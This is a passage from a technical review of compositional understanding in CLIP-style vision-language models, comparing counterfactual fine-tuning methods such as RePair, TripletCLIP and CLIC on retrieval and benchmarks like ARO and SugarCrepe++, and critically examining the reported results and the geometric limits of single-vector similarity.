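All the models in the main comparison are ViT-B/32. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on 29,000 photographs from either Flickr30k or MS-COCO, with five captions per photograph, and tested each one on the collection it was fine-tuned on. All scores are R@1. In text retrieval the query is an image, and in image retrieval it is a caption.

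| Training | Added samples | Flickr30k text | Flickr30k image | MS-COCO text | MS-COCO image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 87.87 | 74.60 | 60.54 | 44.15 |
| NegCLIP | 205,000 | 88.07 | 74.38 | 61.06 | 44.37 |
| False captions by a language model | 145,000 | 88.95 | 74.64 | 61.92 | 45.09 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 145,000 | 87.97 | 74.64 | 60.32 | 44.55 |
| TripletCLIP | 145,000 | 85.11 | 73.47 | 56.06 | 43.20 |
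| RePair, captions only | 47,000 | 88.75 | 76.07 | 62.06 | 45.69 |
| RePair, images only | 60,000 | 89.44 | 75.93 | 61.78 | 45.87 |
| RePair, both | 107,000 | 90.13 | 76.35 | 62.64 | 46.11 |

RePair raised R@1 by 1.75 to 2.26 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The COCO-Counterfactuals method changed it by −0.22 to +0.40 points, and TripletCLIP lowered it in every case.

Edited captions alone produced much of RePair's gain, including in image retrieval. Adding the edited images raised scores by another 1.38 points in Flickr30k text retrieval and by 0.28 to 0.58 points in the other three settings. The edited images also helped on their own, but their gains partly overlapped with those from the captions.

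Although RePair uses fewer samples, it needed more generated images than TripletCLIP. The editor made three versions of each picture, or 180,000 in total, compared with 145,000 for TripletCLIP's data.

### What the re-test says about COCO-Counterfactuals and TripletCLIP

The published COCO-Counterfactuals dataset has 34,820 image-caption pairs, so the 145,000 samples in the re-test must be different data. 145,000 equals 29,000 photographs times five captions. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix on the baselines that they generated one altered caption and one new image for each sample, but they also mention using the "provided counterfactual data". They used FLUX.2 Klein for every method that needed generated images.

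These pairs differ from the published ones in how they were made as well as in number. Le and colleagues generated both images in a pair with shared attention maps and kept the best of 100 attempts. The re-test has one synthetic image per sample, and the appendix does not mention shared attention maps. If the other image was the original photograph, the pairs resemble those of COMO or TripletCLIP more than those of COCO-Counterfactuals. The result is therefore evidence about adding a new caption and image to each training example, but only weak evidence about the published dataset.

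In both this experiment and the original, counterfactuals did almost nothing for ordinary retrieval beyond what fine-tuning on real photographs had already done. When Le and colleagues replaced half of their real data with counterfactuals in the original experiment, the Flickr30k mean stayed the same as with real data alone.

TripletCLIP's drop on Flickr30k fits an earlier result. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with their method, R@5 for text retrieval on Flickr30k fell from 94.6% to 82.6%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 88.4%. TripletCLIP's gains in retrieval came from training models from scratch, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

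The much larger drop on MS-COCO is doubtful. TripletCLIP's R@1 was 4.48 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but its R@5 was higher (84.40 compared with 83.86), and so was its mean reciprocal rank (0.7183 compared with 0.7070), which averages one divided by the position of the right answer. With an R@1 of 56.06 and an R@5 of 84.40, the mean reciprocal rank could be that high only if nearly every right answer in places two to five was in second place, so one of these numbers is probably wrong. The COCO-Counterfactuals method also had a higher mean reciprocal rank than ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO, at 0.7192, so how both methods compare with ordinary fine-tuning depends partly on the measure used.

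Liu and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. Their table of training settings lists "Average over 3 seeds", but they report no standard deviations, and the scores do not look like averages. All 14 of their R@1 scores for text retrieval on MS-COCO equal a whole number of images out of 5,000, and each would do so only about a third of the time if it were an average of three runs.

On Flickr30k, the corresponding 14 scores match whole numbers out of 1,014, to within 0.01 points. The validation set has 1,014 photographs and the test set has 1,000, so the scores seem to come from single runs on the validation set. Researchers normally use that set to choose settings. If Liu and colleagues did so too, the scores are somewhat too high, perhaps most of all for RePair, which has an additional setting, the weight of the local loss. They considered seven values for it.

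On this reading, RePair found the right caption for 914 photographs, ordinary fine-tuning for 891, the COCO-Counterfactuals method for 892 and TripletCLIP for 863. Most standard deviations in Le and colleagues' 25-seed experiments were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the one-photograph difference between ordinary fine-tuning and the COCO-Counterfactuals method is well within that range. RePair's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is probably real, since it is about 2 points in all four settings, but its lead over the best other method is only 0.7 to 1.7 points.

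The re-test also includes no retrieval test that requires a model to match two similar images with two similar captions, the kind of test for which counterfactual pairs should matter most. Each model was tested on the dataset that supplied its training data, and Liu and colleagues leave transfer between datasets to future work.

### The ARO results

ARO does require close distinctions, but only between captions for a single image. In two of its tests, the model chooses between two captions, so chance is 50%. One test covers which object has which attribute, and the other covers which object is on which side of a relation such as "behind". In the two word-order tests, the model chooses among the original caption and four rearranged versions, so chance is 20%. The first five rows of this table come from the re-test, where the models had trained on the MS-COCO sample. The last two rows are the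 original measurements by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

| Model | Relations | Attributes | Word order, MS-COCO | Word order, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 31.1% |
| NegCLIP | 49.3% | 62.0% | 26.7% | 31.5% |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 48.7% | 61.6% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| TripletCLIP | 50.1% | 61.7% | 26.5% | 32.7% |
| RePair | 53.0% | 64.8% | 27.5% | 33.2% |
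| CLIP without fine-tuning, original measurement | 59% | 62% | 46% | 59% |
| NegCLIP, original measurement | 81% | 71% | 86% | 91% |

RePair was 1.4 to 2.2 points better than ordinary fine-tuning. It ranked first among the ten models in the re-test on everything except relations, where SimCLR and ALiA did better. Both of these methods add only altered images. SimCLR distorts photographs, for example by cropping them, and ALiA generates new variants of them.

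The two sets of NegCLIP scores are so far apart that the comparison means little. Part of the gap on relations could come from averaging. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave every relation equal weight to get 81%, but "to the left of" and "to the right of" make up 65% of the test cases, and NegCLIP scored 50% on both. An average over all cases would be much lower.

This cannot explain the word-order scores. NegCLIP's training captions closely resemble those in the test, yet it scored almost 60 points lower in the re-test than in its original results. Liu and colleagues used about a quarter as many photographs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either their version of NegCLIP hardly learned from its false captions or their version of the test differs. If NegCLIP hardly learned from those captions, the other baselines may also have been too weak.

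RePair's word-order scores are also far below those of CLIP without fine-tuning. Unless the two sets of scores come from different tests, RePair recovered only a small part of what fine-tuning had lost.

### Which parts of RePair matter

Liu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time on the MS-COCO sample. These are again R@1 scores.

| Version | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
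|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.64 | 46.11 |
| Unmined seeds | 60.54 | 43.69 |
| Wrong results as negatives, without edits | 60.83 | 44.20 |
| Without the language-model check | 61.98 | 44.87 |
| Without choosing the smallest edit | 62.12 | 45.33 |
| All items in one global batch | 61.42 | 44.36 |
| Negatives only | 61.64 | 44.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.54 | 44.15 |

The choice of seeds, the images and captions to be edited, made the largest difference. When Liu and colleagues chose them without regard to CLIP's search results, the method lost its entire advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that targeting the model's own failures is essential.

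The experiment does not isolate that factor. A photograph that CLIP retrieves for the chess caption already shows a chess board and a seated person, so a small edit is enough. An arbitrary photograph might show a bus, and nearly everything in it would have to be replaced. If the unmined seeds were arbitrary, the experiment removed both the close resemblance and the link to CLIP's failures. Choosing similar photographs with an unrelated model would separate the two, and might show that the benefit comes from starting with a similar photograph, whether or not CLIP confused it with the right one.

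Repeating the mining and editing with the trained model added 0.38 points in text retrieval and 0.21 in image retrieval in the second round, and 0.09 and 0.08 in the third. These rounds also increased the number of edits, so it is unclear whether the small gains came from using the trained model's failures or from having more edits.

Using the wrongly retrieved images as negatives without editing them brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the corrected versions matter. But it is unclear whether this test included those images' original captions. A group of three real photographs with their real captions would provide close alternatives and a right answer for each, without any editing. NegCLIP already adds similar photographs and their captions to its batches. Without a comparison with such unedited groups, the value of the edits remains uncertain.

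Removing the hard positives, whose general merits the next section discusses, lowered both text and image retrieval by about one point. Putting all the items into one global batch lowered text retrieval by 1.22 points and image retrieval by 1.75. Liu and colleagues suspect that mixing edited items into the whole batch dilutes the signal and distorts the general arrangement of the vectors. False negatives could also contribute. The edited chess picture and the photograph of the lone player both fit the same caption, and if the loss allows only one right answer, it pushes the other image away from the caption.

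### Better and worse image editors

With the rest of the method unchanged, the choice of image editor affected the results about as much as RePair itself did:

| Edited images in RePair | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None (edited captions only) | 62.06 | 45.69 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 61.07 | 43.86 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | 61.82 | 45.01 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion parameters | 62.64 | 46.11 |
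| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.86 | 46.35 |

With InstructPix2Pix, the oldest of these editors, RePair did worse on image retrieval than ordinary fine-tuning. With the smaller FLUX model, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with edited captions alone. Adding edited images improved on edited captions alone only with the two strongest editors.

In COCO-Counterfactuals, by contrast, removing the images that annotators had rejected made little difference, probably because the two members of a counterfactual pair rarely shared a batch. RePair's local loss constantly makes close comparisons, so errors in the edited images or labels do more harm. Dropping the language-model check lowered image retrieval by 1.24 points, which is consistent with this.

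People also examined 800 of the edits made for the main experiments, 200 for each combination of dataset and search direction. They judged that 92.5% formed a valid contrast with the unedited image.

| Judgment | Edited captions | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited version was wrong for the query | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| The edited version matches the query | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| The shared content is preserved | 99.3% | 94.8% |
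| The edit changes only what it should | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| The two versions form a valid contrast | 95.5% | 89.5% |

On MS-COCO, 92.0% of the edited images were valid, compared with 87.0% on Flickr30k. Annotators for COCO-Counterfactuals matched 73% of images to the right caption, but they were answering a different question. Much of the improvement probably comes from newer image-editing tools and from starting with photographs that need only a small change.

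Of the 60 edits that fell short, 34 did not fully match the query, for example because the number of people was still wrong. Another 21, all of them images, had rebuilt the scene instead of changing one part of it. Liu and colleagues think weak editors are harmful because of this fault. They did not have people check the InstructPix2Pix images, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Smaller gains with more data or a larger model

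When Liu and colleagues trained on all 113,000 MS-COCO training photographs, RePair's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning in image retrieval shrank from 1.96 to 0.93 points. With ViT-L/14 on the smaller sample, its advantage was 1.48 points in text retrieval (73.48 versus 72.00) and 0.75 in image retrieval (55.94 versus 55.19). The researchers suggest that adding photographs corrects many of the same near misses as repairing failures does, and that a stronger model makes fewer of them to begin with.

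Mining also determines which errors the edits can correct. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of the MS-COCO edits, 48% of the wrongly retrieved images showed a wrong object, 16% a wrong relation, 12% a wrong number and 11% a wrong attribute, and one case could have several errors. Mining can find a confusion only if the collection contains a similar image that differs in that respect. For example, if no training photograph shows the same scene with left and right swapped, CLIP's confusion of the two never appears in its search results, and RePair makes no edit to correct it.

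## Whether trained models follow meaning or wording

Training on false captions can teach a model to give a low score to anything that looks altered, including a caption in which a synonym has replaced a word. RePair's training included hard positives, and removing them lowered its retrieval score by about a point, but retrieval scores don't measure how a model treats paraphrases. Researchers have mostly tested paraphrases on models trained with altered captions rather than altered images, so the results may not hold for models trained on counterfactual pairs.

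### One caption, one paraphrase and one false variant

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, give the example of a photograph of brown grass. These are the scores from three versions of CLIP:

| Caption | No further training | Trained on false captions | Trained on false captions and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
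| "chestnut grass" (paraphrase) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

The original CLIP scores the false caption, "blue", above the correct one, "brown", so it fails the usual two-caption test. Training on false captions corrects that order, but the paraphrase then scores lowest of the three captions. Only the last model scores both correct captions above the false one.

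An item counts as correct if the model scores both true captions above the false one. Two of the six possible orders satisfy this, so chance is 33.3%. Kamath and colleagues call a result brittle if the false caption scores between the two true ones, which also happens 33.3% of the time by chance.

Their dataset has 56,191 items. In 27,443 of them, the paraphrase replaces a word or phrase. For example, "white horse in field" becomes "white horse within field", and the false variant is "white horse out of field". In the other 28,748, the paraphrase changes the order of the phrases. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat", and the false variant describes an open cat and a crouched door. On samples of 100 items of each kind, people scored 97% and 100%, respectively.

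### What models learn from false captions

Kamath and colleagues tested seven versions of ViT-B/32 that other teams had fine-tuned with false captions. These versions include SVLC, trained on captions with a replaced word or phrase, and DAC-LLM, trained with several added captions per image, written by a language model. For the items with replaced words, the table shows which correct captions scored higher than the false one, as derived from the published accuracy and brittleness scores.

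| Model | Both | Only the original | Only the paraphrase | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% | 30.0% |
| NegCLIP | 52.1% | 16.6% | 4.9% | 26.4% |
| SVLC | 44.5% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 48.9% | 38.7% | 1.4% | 11.0% |

DAC-LLM scores 87.6% when choosing between only the original caption and the false one, 26 points more than CLIP. Its lead shrinks to 2.1 points when the paraphrase is included. When DAC-LLM ranks only one of the two correct captions above the false one, that caption is almost always the original, as one would expect from a model that has learned to detect altered captions.

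Some paraphrases are poor. Over a third of the relation paraphrases replace "in" with "within", which sounds stilted, and a cloud "above" a hill becomes a cloud "on top of" it, which is arguably a different scene. But CLIP showed a much smaller imbalance on the same captions, so bad paraphrases cannot explain the imbalance that training added.

In the items with a changed order, by contrast, NegCLIP got only the original right in 14.2% of cases and only the paraphrase right in 12.2%. For CLIP, the figures were 10.9% and 10.8%. Both models respond inconsistently to word order, but they hardly favour the original order.

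Kamath and colleagues conclude that training with false captions makes models oversensitive, and that brittleness rises in almost all cases. It rose in 10 of 14 comparisons. The share of items for which the model ranked both correct captions highest also rose in 11 of the 14, so most of these models learned something useful, though much less than the two-caption test suggests.

### SugarCrepe with paraphrases added

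*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) added a paraphrase to each of 4,757 SugarCrepe items. The language model Mistral 7B wrote the paraphrases and checked them in a separate step, and two experts corrected the remaining errors. Each paraphrase rewords the whole caption. For example, "A tractor and two boats beside the water" becomes "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", while the false caption puts them far from the water. The dataset uses Kamath and colleagues' scoring rule. People scored between 97% and 100% on each type of change.

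In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein compared several ViT-B/32 models on both tests, including their own, CLIC.

| Model | Replaced words: SugarCrepe | Replaced words: SugarCrepe++ | Swapped words: SugarCrepe | Swapped words: SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |
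| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| TripletCLIP | 88.0% | 73.5% | 69.6% | 43.4% |
| CLIC | 84.8% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 61.5% |

SugarCrepe++ adds a condition, so every model scores lower on it, and the useful comparison is with CLIP in the same column. NegCLIP kept most of its lead over CLIP on swapped words but only 1.0 of 5.4 points on replaced words. On replaced relations, Dumpala and colleagues found that it went from four points above CLIP to four below. DAC-LLM went from 9 points above CLIP to 16 below on replaced words, and its score on swapped words is slightly below chance. It did much better on Kamath and colleagues' paraphrases, probably because those change little of the sentence.

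Such reversals may also have causes other than false captions. ALBEF and XVLM, two pretrained models with different designs and training objectives, also beat CLIP on every type of change in SugarCrepe and lost to it on every type in SugarCrepe++.

### Adding paraphrases to the training data

If false captions teach a model that altered means wrong, matched paraphrases ought to restore the balance. To test this, Kamath and colleagues used Llama 2 to write a paraphrase of each of 591,753 MS-COCO captions, and a program made a false variant of each. They then trained CLIP with and without the paraphrases:

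| Test items | Training | Both | Only the original | Only the paraphrase | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | False captions | 55.7% | 18.2% | 2.8% | 23.3% |
| Replaced words | False captions and paraphrases | 58.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 25.1% |
| Changed order | False captions | 60.5% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| Changed order | False captions and paraphrases | 61.1% | 12.1% | 10.8% | 16.0% |

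The paraphrases removed much of the bias towards the original wording, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 and 0.6 points. The share of items with neither caption right rose by nearly two points in both cases. The model had become somewhat less sensitive to all changes, including harmful ones. A model trained only on paraphrases had the lowest brittleness on replaced words (15.8%) but an accuracy of only 49.8%, so low brittleness is not a good sign by itself.

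The kind of paraphrase used in training also matters. One version of SVLC also trains on freer paraphrases of the whole caption. Compared with the version without them, its accuracy was about the same on replaced words (45.0%) but fell from 61.6% to 45.4% on changed order. Kamath and colleagues write that these paraphrases increased oversensitivity. Their results support this for changed order, where brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8%, but not for replaced words, where it fell from 39.9% to 29.8%.

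### CLIC: four right captions and one false one

CLIC joins two random photographs into one picture. If one shows a horse eating grass and the other a dog chasing a cat, the picture gets five captions:

- "The horse is eating the grass. The dog is chasing the cat."
- The same two sentences in reverse order.
- Two more captions, each joining a further sentence about one photograph to a further sentence about the other.
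- The false caption, in which a program has exchanged one word between the sentences: "The dog is eating the grass. The horse is chasing the cat."

Swapping words within a single caption often leaves it true, as with "a black and gray backpack". Swaps between unrelated photographs rarely do. For each joined picture, the part of the loss that uses the false caption is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log\left(1+e^{\,s(u,n)-s(u,p_k)}\right)$$

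where $u$ is the picture, $p_1$ to $p_4$ are its right captions, $n$ is the false one and $s$ is CLIP's scaled similarity. All four right captions have to beat the false one, so a model that marked down every departure from the first caption would do badly on the other three. CLIC also uses CLIP's ordinary loss, and an extra term that draws the first two captions' vectors together. Every second training step uses single photographs in the usual way. Only the text encoder learns.

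Training with CLIC on about 850,000 images with detailed machine-written captions raised CLIP's average on SugarCrepe++ from 60.0% to 70.3%. It also raised the average of CLIPS, a much stronger model, from 71.9% to 81.0%.

Peleg and colleagues built the method up step by step on another set of a million images. The text-only score in this table counts an item as correct if the vectors of the two correct captions are closer to each other than either is to the false caption's vector. The retrieval score is R@5 for finding captions on MS-COCO.

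| Training | SugarCrepe++ replaced / swapped | Text-only replaced / swapped | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 45.7% | 60.5% / 25.9% | 74.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, single photographs | 69.6% / 49.8% | 69.2% / 35.9% | 76.4% |
| Joined photographs, one caption | 69.8% / 49.3% | 66.7% / 35.9% | 76.5% |
| With the false caption | 68.7% / 53.7% | 63.6% / 34.2% | 73.9% |
| With the other right captions | 74.2% / 59.0% | 47.4% / 19.5% | 61.3% |
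| Full CLIC | 75.6% / 61.1% | 60.1% / 27.9% | 75.9% |

The extra correct captions raised SugarCrepe++ scores by more than five points on both kinds of change, a much better result for matched positives than Kamath and colleagues got. In a separate comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the captions with new sentences, and little came from reversing the order.

The same step cut the text-only scores by about 15 points and retrieval by 12.6. The ordinary training steps then restored retrieval, but brought the text-only scores back only to roughly CLIP's level, well below those from ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because the new sentences describe other details of the photographs. The loss teaches the model that all four captions fit the picture, but not that two of them mean the same thing.

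Full CLIC raised R@5 for image retrieval on MS-COCO from 54.6% to 60.0%. On Flickr30k, image retrieval rose from 83.5% to 86.7% and text retrieval stayed at about 95%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs did slightly better than CLIC on MS-COCO, with 60.4% for image retrieval and 76.4% for text retrieval, although Peleg and colleagues present better retrieval as a benefit of their method. The detailed captions probably produced the retrieval gain, and CLIC kept that gain while improving SugarCrepe++ scores.

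### Half-truths: when an added error raises the score

Paraphrase tests catch models that wrongly reject accurate captions. Kargi and colleagues test for the opposite fault, scoring a partly false description above a shorter true one. For a photograph of a dog without a skateboard, "a dog" should score higher than "a dog on a skateboard". CLIP preferred the true description in 40.6% of about 25,600 automatically built comparisons, and in only 34.0% of the 509 hand-checked comparisons in a revised version of the test.

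Kargi and colleagues blame contrastive training for matching whole captions to images without requiring each part of a caption to be right. Length could also play a role, because "a dog" is shorter than most captions in CLIP's training data and any addition might make it look more typical. A stricter version of the test controls for this by including a description with a correct addition. To pass, the model must score that description highest, the short description second and the half-truth lowest. Random scoring would pass 1/6 of the time, or 16.7%.

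| Model | Short description beats half-truth | All three in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 18.9% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 32.2% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 58.2% |

CS-CLIP (Component-Supervised CLIP) is the proposed remedy. A language model splits each MS-COCO caption into parts, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and writes a false version of each, such as "white horse" or "horse inside barn". CS-CLIP adds to NegCLIP's loss a term that trains the model to match each image more closely with the correct parts of its caption than with their false versions or with parts of other images' captions.

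When CS-CLIP rejected a half-truth, it failed to prefer the matching correct addition in about 24% of cases, compared with 40% for NegCLIP and 44% for CLIP, so it does not simply prefer short descriptions.

The false parts were essential, since accuracy was 47.7% without them. Splitting the captions mattered less, since accuracy was about 75% when the false parts were placed inside whole captions.

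The language model Qwen wrote the false parts for both training and this test. When Mistral wrote the test items instead, CS-CLIP's accuracy on false relations dropped from 79.2% to 63.4%. A version of CS-CLIP trained on Mistral's false parts scored even lower on Mistral's items, at 55.0%, so training on Qwen's style doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

CS-CLIP also did better than NegCLIP on paraphrases, scoring 67.4% on SugarCrepe++ compared with 62.7%, although the two were level on SugarCrepe. Its training includes no paraphrases, but the correct parts are also true descriptions in a different form and may serve a similar purpose.

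Training CS-CLIP on false captions without images of their own helped it choose captions but did little to help it choose images. Over 16 tests, it averaged 57.8% at choosing captions, compared with 52.8% for plain fine-tuning. On the seven tests that also offer several images, it averaged 39.8% at choosing images and 27.8% on the group score, compared with 39.4% and 27.2% for plain fine-tuning.

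### Models trained on generated images

Training on counterfactual pairs should be less likely to make a model oversensitive to wording, because each altered caption correctly describes its own image. Results for the fine-tuned version of TripletCLIP partly support this. Its eight-point lead over CLIP on replaced words halved when SugarCrepe++ added paraphrases. On replaced relations, where NegCLIP fell below CLIP, TripletCLIP stayed almost six points above CLIP. But on swapped words, it went from seven points ahead of CLIP to two points behind.

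Training from scratch gives a clearer gain. Kargi and colleagues measured 55.4% on SugarCrepe++ for TripletCLIP and 46.0% for LaCLIP, its baseline without altered captions or images. TripletCLIP's group scores were also higher on COCO-Counterfactuals (31.1% compared with 23.9%) and VisMin (15.2% compared with 13.0%). These comparisons don't separate the effect of the altered images from that of the altered captions. NegCLIP++, which uses the same altered captions without the images, would be the right control, but the SugarCrepe++ comparisons omit it. They also include no model trained on COCO-Counterfactuals or VisMin.

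SPARCL provides the best evidence on whether giving false captions their own images is enough to make a model follow meaning rather than wording. When Li and Li removed the paraphrases from a simpler version of SPARCL but kept those images, it scored lower on SugarCrepe++ than the original CLIP.

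## Whether the limit lies in the data or in the single similarity score

CLIP reduces an image and a caption to one vector each and compares them with a single similarity score. If that score cannot reflect which colour belongs to which object, there is a limit to how much better training pairs can help. Researchers disagree about where the information is lost. The evidence suggests that a single score can carry it, but that after training it rarely does so on kinds of data not used in training.

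### A red cube and a blue sphere

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same two colours and the same two shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. An encoder that added up one vector per feature would therefore give both pictures the same vector. Researchers call such a model a bag of words and say it lacks binding, the link between an attribute and its object.

Let $v_0$ and $t_0$ be the vectors of the first picture and its caption, and $v_1$ and $t_1$ those of the second. Then $D$, the lead of the correct pairings over the incorrect ones from VisMin's position test, can be written as

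$$D=(v_0-v_1)\cdot(t_0-t_1)$$

To choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption, a model needs a positive dot product between two differences, one between the picture vectors and the other between the caption vectors. The dot product is zero if the two pictures share a vector or the two captions do. It is also zero if the two differences are at right angles. In that case, each encoder gives its two inputs different vectors, but the similarity scores cannot match both pictures to the right captions.

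### Binding inside each encoder

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found evidence that CLIP's image and text vectors contain the colour of each shape, even though the similarity score between them doesn't reliably reflect it. On rendered scenes of two simple shapes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained a linear classifier for each shape to predict its colour from CLIP's unchanged vectors, and tested it on combinations of colour and shape that it had not seen. The classifiers were right for 96% of images and 100% of captions.

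With eight colours, guessing would give 12%, but about 50% is a fairer baseline because a vector that listed both colours without linking them to shapes would still narrow the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise colours without binding them to shapes, and classifiers on those encoders' vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. The image result is therefore much stronger evidence than the caption result. Image accuracy fell to around 60% in scenes with many objects.

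To align the two encoders, Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every caption vector by a matrix $A$, making the score $v\cdot At$. They trained only the matrix, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on the rendered scenes rose from 58% to 95%, and fine-tuning all of CLIP raised it to 100%. The correct and swapped captions read equally naturally, so a preference for certain wording cannot explain the gain. A single score can therefore distinguish these scenes, since the score is still one dot product between two vectors.

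On photographs, the matrix did about as well as NegCLIP, though it had only 262,000 trained parameters compared with NegCLIP's 151 million. Accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on ARO's relation tests and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swap tests. Some of those gains may come from the wording of the captions, since the false captions had no images of their own.

### The geometric argument against a single vector

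In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no training can solve the problem. They assume perfect encoders in a small world of mutually exclusive objects, with one typical image per object and all vectors of length 1. They require an image to score higher with an object it contains than with one it lacks, and images of the same object to stay close when only an attribute changes.

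Their proof starts with an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. It seeks the vector most similar to those of $x$ and $y$ and least similar to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1. Next, an attribute $a$ shifts an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's text vector:

$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

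Here $i$ gives an image's vector, $t$ a text's vector, and $\delta$ is small. The weight $p$ depends only on $\delta$ and on the angle between object and attribute, which the proof assumes is the same for both objects. Adding the vectors of the red cube and the blue sphere then gives

$$i(x_a,y_b)=\frac{(1-\delta)\,(i(x)+i(y))+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)}{2}=i(x_b,y_a)$$

where $q$ is the weight of the other attribute, $b$. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the swapped scene has the same vector. Kang and colleagues give related arguments for position and negation, and conclude that retraining or re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help.

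The proof assumes that each scene has the single best vector, but its requirements are only that some scores exceed others. Suppose that the red-cube picture and its caption both receive a small extra component $\varepsilon u$, in a direction $u$ that nothing else uses, while the swapped picture and caption receive $-\varepsilon u$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every ranking of objects stays the same, but $D$ becomes about $4\varepsilon^2$, and all four choices can be right. A real model would need such components for a great many scenes, so capacity may still be a limit, but the proof does not establish one.

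Real CLIP vectors also differ from the ones in the argument. A classifier named the colours with 96% accuracy, which would have been impossible if swapped scenes shared an image vector. Object vectors that cluster in one region also do not add up to zero, and *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes the real space as having "structured and non-uniform density".

Kang and colleagues' remedy is useful even if their proof fails. They keep a vector for every caption token and every image patch (a small square of the picture) and compute the similarity between each token and each patch. A small network then scores the resulting map. For words such as "left of", the network receives a fixed random code instead of CLIP's similarities. On What's Up, which tests object positions, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the fixed codes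 lowered the accuracy of a version trained on synthetic scenes from 62.6% to 48.6%.

Fine-tuning CLIP on those synthetic scenes left it at 25.5%, which they take as support for the proof. However, they trained all their networks at a learning rate of 0.001, 2,000 times the rate Le and colleagues used for CLIP, so the comparison may not be good evidence of what careful fine-tuning can do. The map also has drawbacks. The network has to process every combination of image and caption, and accuracy at classifying flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%.

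### Matching regions to parts of the caption

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, changed only the scoring and left the encoders untouched. They cut each image into as many as 270 overlapping crops and split the caption into phrases, such as "red cube" and "blue sphere", plus the whole caption. Each of these $M$ segments takes the score of its best crop, and the final score is the average:

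$$s(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,\cos(v_i,t_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of crop $i$ and $t_j$ that of segment $j$. In the red-cube picture, "red cube" finds a crop that fits it fully, while "blue cube" from the swapped caption finds none.

Their test, BiSCoR-Ctrl, has 1,000 pairs of rendered scenes for each of four kinds of swap. The "quantity" scenes exchange the numbers of two kinds of object. These are group scores, for which chance is 16.7%:

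| Model and scoring | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one vector each | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| CLIP, matched regions | 76.5% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 2.5% | 24.9% |
| Largest SigLIP 2, one vector each | 6.0% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Largest SigLIP 2, matched regions | 96.2% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 19.7% | 56.4% |

CLIP's average gain of 23.5 points comes mostly from colour, and its other three scores remain below chance. The method probably fails on size because it enlarges every crop to the same dimensions, which makes a small cube look like a large one. Splitting the captions with an automatic parser worked about as well as using the test's own annotations, with an average of 25.5%. The earlier *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* used the same idea and found the crops essential to the gain.

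Miranda and colleagues also trained a small transformer to match images and captions using CLIP's patch and token vectors, again without changing the encoders. It has 13.3 million parameters, 8.8% as many as CLIP. They compared it with fine-tuning CLIP, using either MS-COCO or TROHN-Img, the set that adds false captions and images generated from them. The BiVLC columns are group scores for replaced, added and swapped content.

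| Training of CLIP | BiVLC replaced | BiVLC added | BiVLC swapped | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 39.6% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning, MS-COCO | 69.9% | 51.6% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning, TROHN-Img | 76.6% | 68.0% | 27.9% | 1.9% |
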